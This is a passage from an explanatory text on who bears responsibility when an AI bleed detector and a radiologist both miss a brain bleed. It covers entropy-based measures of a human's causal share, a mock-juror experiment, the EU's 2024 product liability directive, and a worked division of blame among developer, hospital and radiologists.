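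Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that giving one person more responsibility leaves less for the others. If an agent ignores good instructions because of a design fault, its user and its developer can both owe a full answer. The same reasoning would let the patient demand full answers from the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. However, their account covers only one person supervising AI agents and leaves out institutions, so applying it to a hospital goes beyond what they claim. The account also doesn't settle who has to pay.

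### Measuring the reviewer's share

The ResQu model by Douer and Meyer measures how much of a system's decisions the human determines. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable Z can take several values, each with probability p(z), its entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The human's causal responsibility is the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once all the automation's variables are known, divided by the total uncertainty:

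Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final decision, Y₁ to Yₘ are the data the automation collects, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. If the reviewer sees only the AI's classification, Y, and then makes the final decision, the formula becomes

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Suppose an AI flags 500 of 1,000 scans and clears the other 500, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. The first radiologist always agrees with it, so half of the final reports are positive and

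H(Z) = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

Anyone who knows the AI's output also knows what the report will say. No uncertainty remains, so H(Z | Y) is 0 and the radiologist's score is 0 / 1 = 0.

A second radiologist reads the images and the patient's history, then changes 50 of the flagged scans to clear and 50 of the clear ones to positive. Half of the reports are still positive, so H(Z) is still 1 bit. But the AI's output now predicts the report only 90 per cent of the time:

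H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

This radiologist changed 10 per cent of the reports but scores 0.47, because the score measures uncertainty and even a few unpredictable overrides add a lot of it.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system in which a person and a machine each have different information about a possible target. If the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, an ideally rational person's share of responsibility fell below 20 per cent. If the machine was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. The share was the same whether the person had to approve an attack or could only stop one, though the model ignores time pressure.

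### Why a causal share is not blame

The score measures influence, whether good or bad. A radiologist who ignored the AI and tossed a coin for every scan would score 1. A radiologist who reversed every output would score 0, because the AI's output would still predict the report perfectly.

A person can also cause harm without deserving blame, as in Coeckelbergh's example of a young child who hurts someone. Conversely, a radiologist who approves everything without looking has a causal share of zero but may deserve serious blame for not using the images, time and authority they had. Another radiologist may score zero because the hospital gave them only the AI's answer, so the score can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

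The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular harm. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for a single past decision. They begin with the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than two billion dollars through unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive and two other managers resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning, since warning systems often raise false alarms.

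Their first measure estimates how far the person's own information, as opposed to the system's, shaped their view of the situation. The second estimates how reasonable their action was:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

U is the expected value of an action, given what the person knew at the time. Suppose a missed bleed counts as 20 units of harm and asking a colleague for a second look counts as 0.5. If the evidence suggests a 5 per cent chance of a bleed, signing the report has an expected harm of 0.05 × 20 = 1. Asking the colleague has an expected harm of 0.5, assuming the colleague would find any bleed, so asking is better and signing scores e^−1 / e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61. If the chance of a bleed is 20 per cent, the expected harm of signing rises to 4 and its score falls to about 0.03.

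These scores are not percentages of blame. Doubling the number of units assigned to each harm would lower the first score from 0.61 to 0.37, even though the choice would be the same. The measure also rates choices relative to the information people had, so a radiologist who barely looked at the scan could still score well. An investigator has to ask separately whether the radiologist should have looked longer.

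### How mock jurors judge radiologists

The 2025 experiment reported by Brown University shows how the AI's answer can affect blame. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found, and what jurors learned about its error rates.

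In every version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the same bleed. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

Part of this difference may be reasonable, because a flag gives a doctor a reason to look again. That reason is weaker if the flags are often wrong, and jurors may not know how often they are. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests that people often think AI gets everything right. The result gives some support to radiologists' worry that overriding an AI leaves them legally vulnerable.

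In the opening case, the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. Learning the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient in that situation. This is slightly odd, because a radiologist who knows that the AI misses bleeds has more reason to check for them. Jurors may have taken the error rate as a sign that such bleeds are hard to find.

The jurors decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the experiment can't show how they would have divided responsibility among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. In the later Penn State experiment, the order of reading changed the verdict, which suggests that a hospital's choices can affect how jurors judge its staff.

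### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved this cut-off one day earlier.

Under these rules, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts also have to consider the product's instructions and foreseeable use. A detector isn't defective just because it sometimes misses a bleed, but a court could well find a defect if the detector often missed bleeds on a common type of scanner and the developer gave no warning.

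Patients usually can't inspect the software. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

Human review doesn't reduce what a developer owes the patient for a defect. If the detector's defect and the radiologist's mistake together cause 900,000 euros of damage, the patient can claim all of it from the developer. The developer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. If two companies are liable under the directive, such as the developer and the maker of a faulty component, the patient can claim the full amount from either.

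A hospital that only uses the detector is normally not a manufacturer, so a claim about its staffing depends on other national law. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it develops a detector for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. Choosing a threshold within the range the developer offers would probably not be a substantial modification.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and personal data. Someone who loses only money because of a wrongful loan refusal or a false debt like those raised under Robodebt would need a different legal basis for a claim.

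Developers can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence can leave a patient without compensation from the developer in the kind of case that worried Matthias. Countries can depart from this rule, and Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The defence wouldn't help the developer in the opening case, because that developer knew about the problem from its own tests.

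EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that it had passed the law. In Austria, no government bill had reached parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company without a national law, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

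The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

### Who answers for the missed bleed

Before dividing responsibility for the missed bleed, the investigator has to find out what each person could have changed. Running the scan through the detector at the old threshold would show whether the detector would have flagged it. Other radiologists could read the scan mixed in with many others, without knowing that it was part of an investigation, some with 40 seconds per scan and others with the usual time.

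Suppose the old threshold would have produced a flag. Six of ten radiologists miss the bleed in 40 seconds, but only one in ten misses it with the usual time. The night's records also show that the radiologist had too many urgent scans to spend longer on each. Responsibility could then look like this:

| Who | What they have to answer for | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not disclosing a known weakness | Serious, because it knew of the danger and could easily have warned the hospital |
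| Hospital management | Cutting the night shift without testing whether one radiologist could cope | Serious, because it could foresee the shortage of time |
| Senior radiologist | Raising the threshold without checking for extra misses | Moderate, because the check was part of the job but the developer had withheld relevant information |
| Reporting radiologist | Signing a report that missed the bleed | Little or none, because most colleagues would have missed it in the same conditions |

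The radiologist still owes the patient an honest account of the reading, including how long it took. The hospital should explain the staffing and the threshold itself, so that the radiologist doesn't have to defend other people's decisions. If the detector went on the market after 8 December 2026 and a court finds it defective, the developer could have to pay the patient's full compensation, but that would not excuse the hospital's staffing decision.

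Different facts would change how much blame each party deserves. If the radiologist had been given only four scans to read that night and had still spent only 40 seconds on this one, they would deserve much more blame, though the developer would deserve no less for hiding the fault. If the radiologist had twice warned management that the workload was unsafe, management could not claim that it didn't know.
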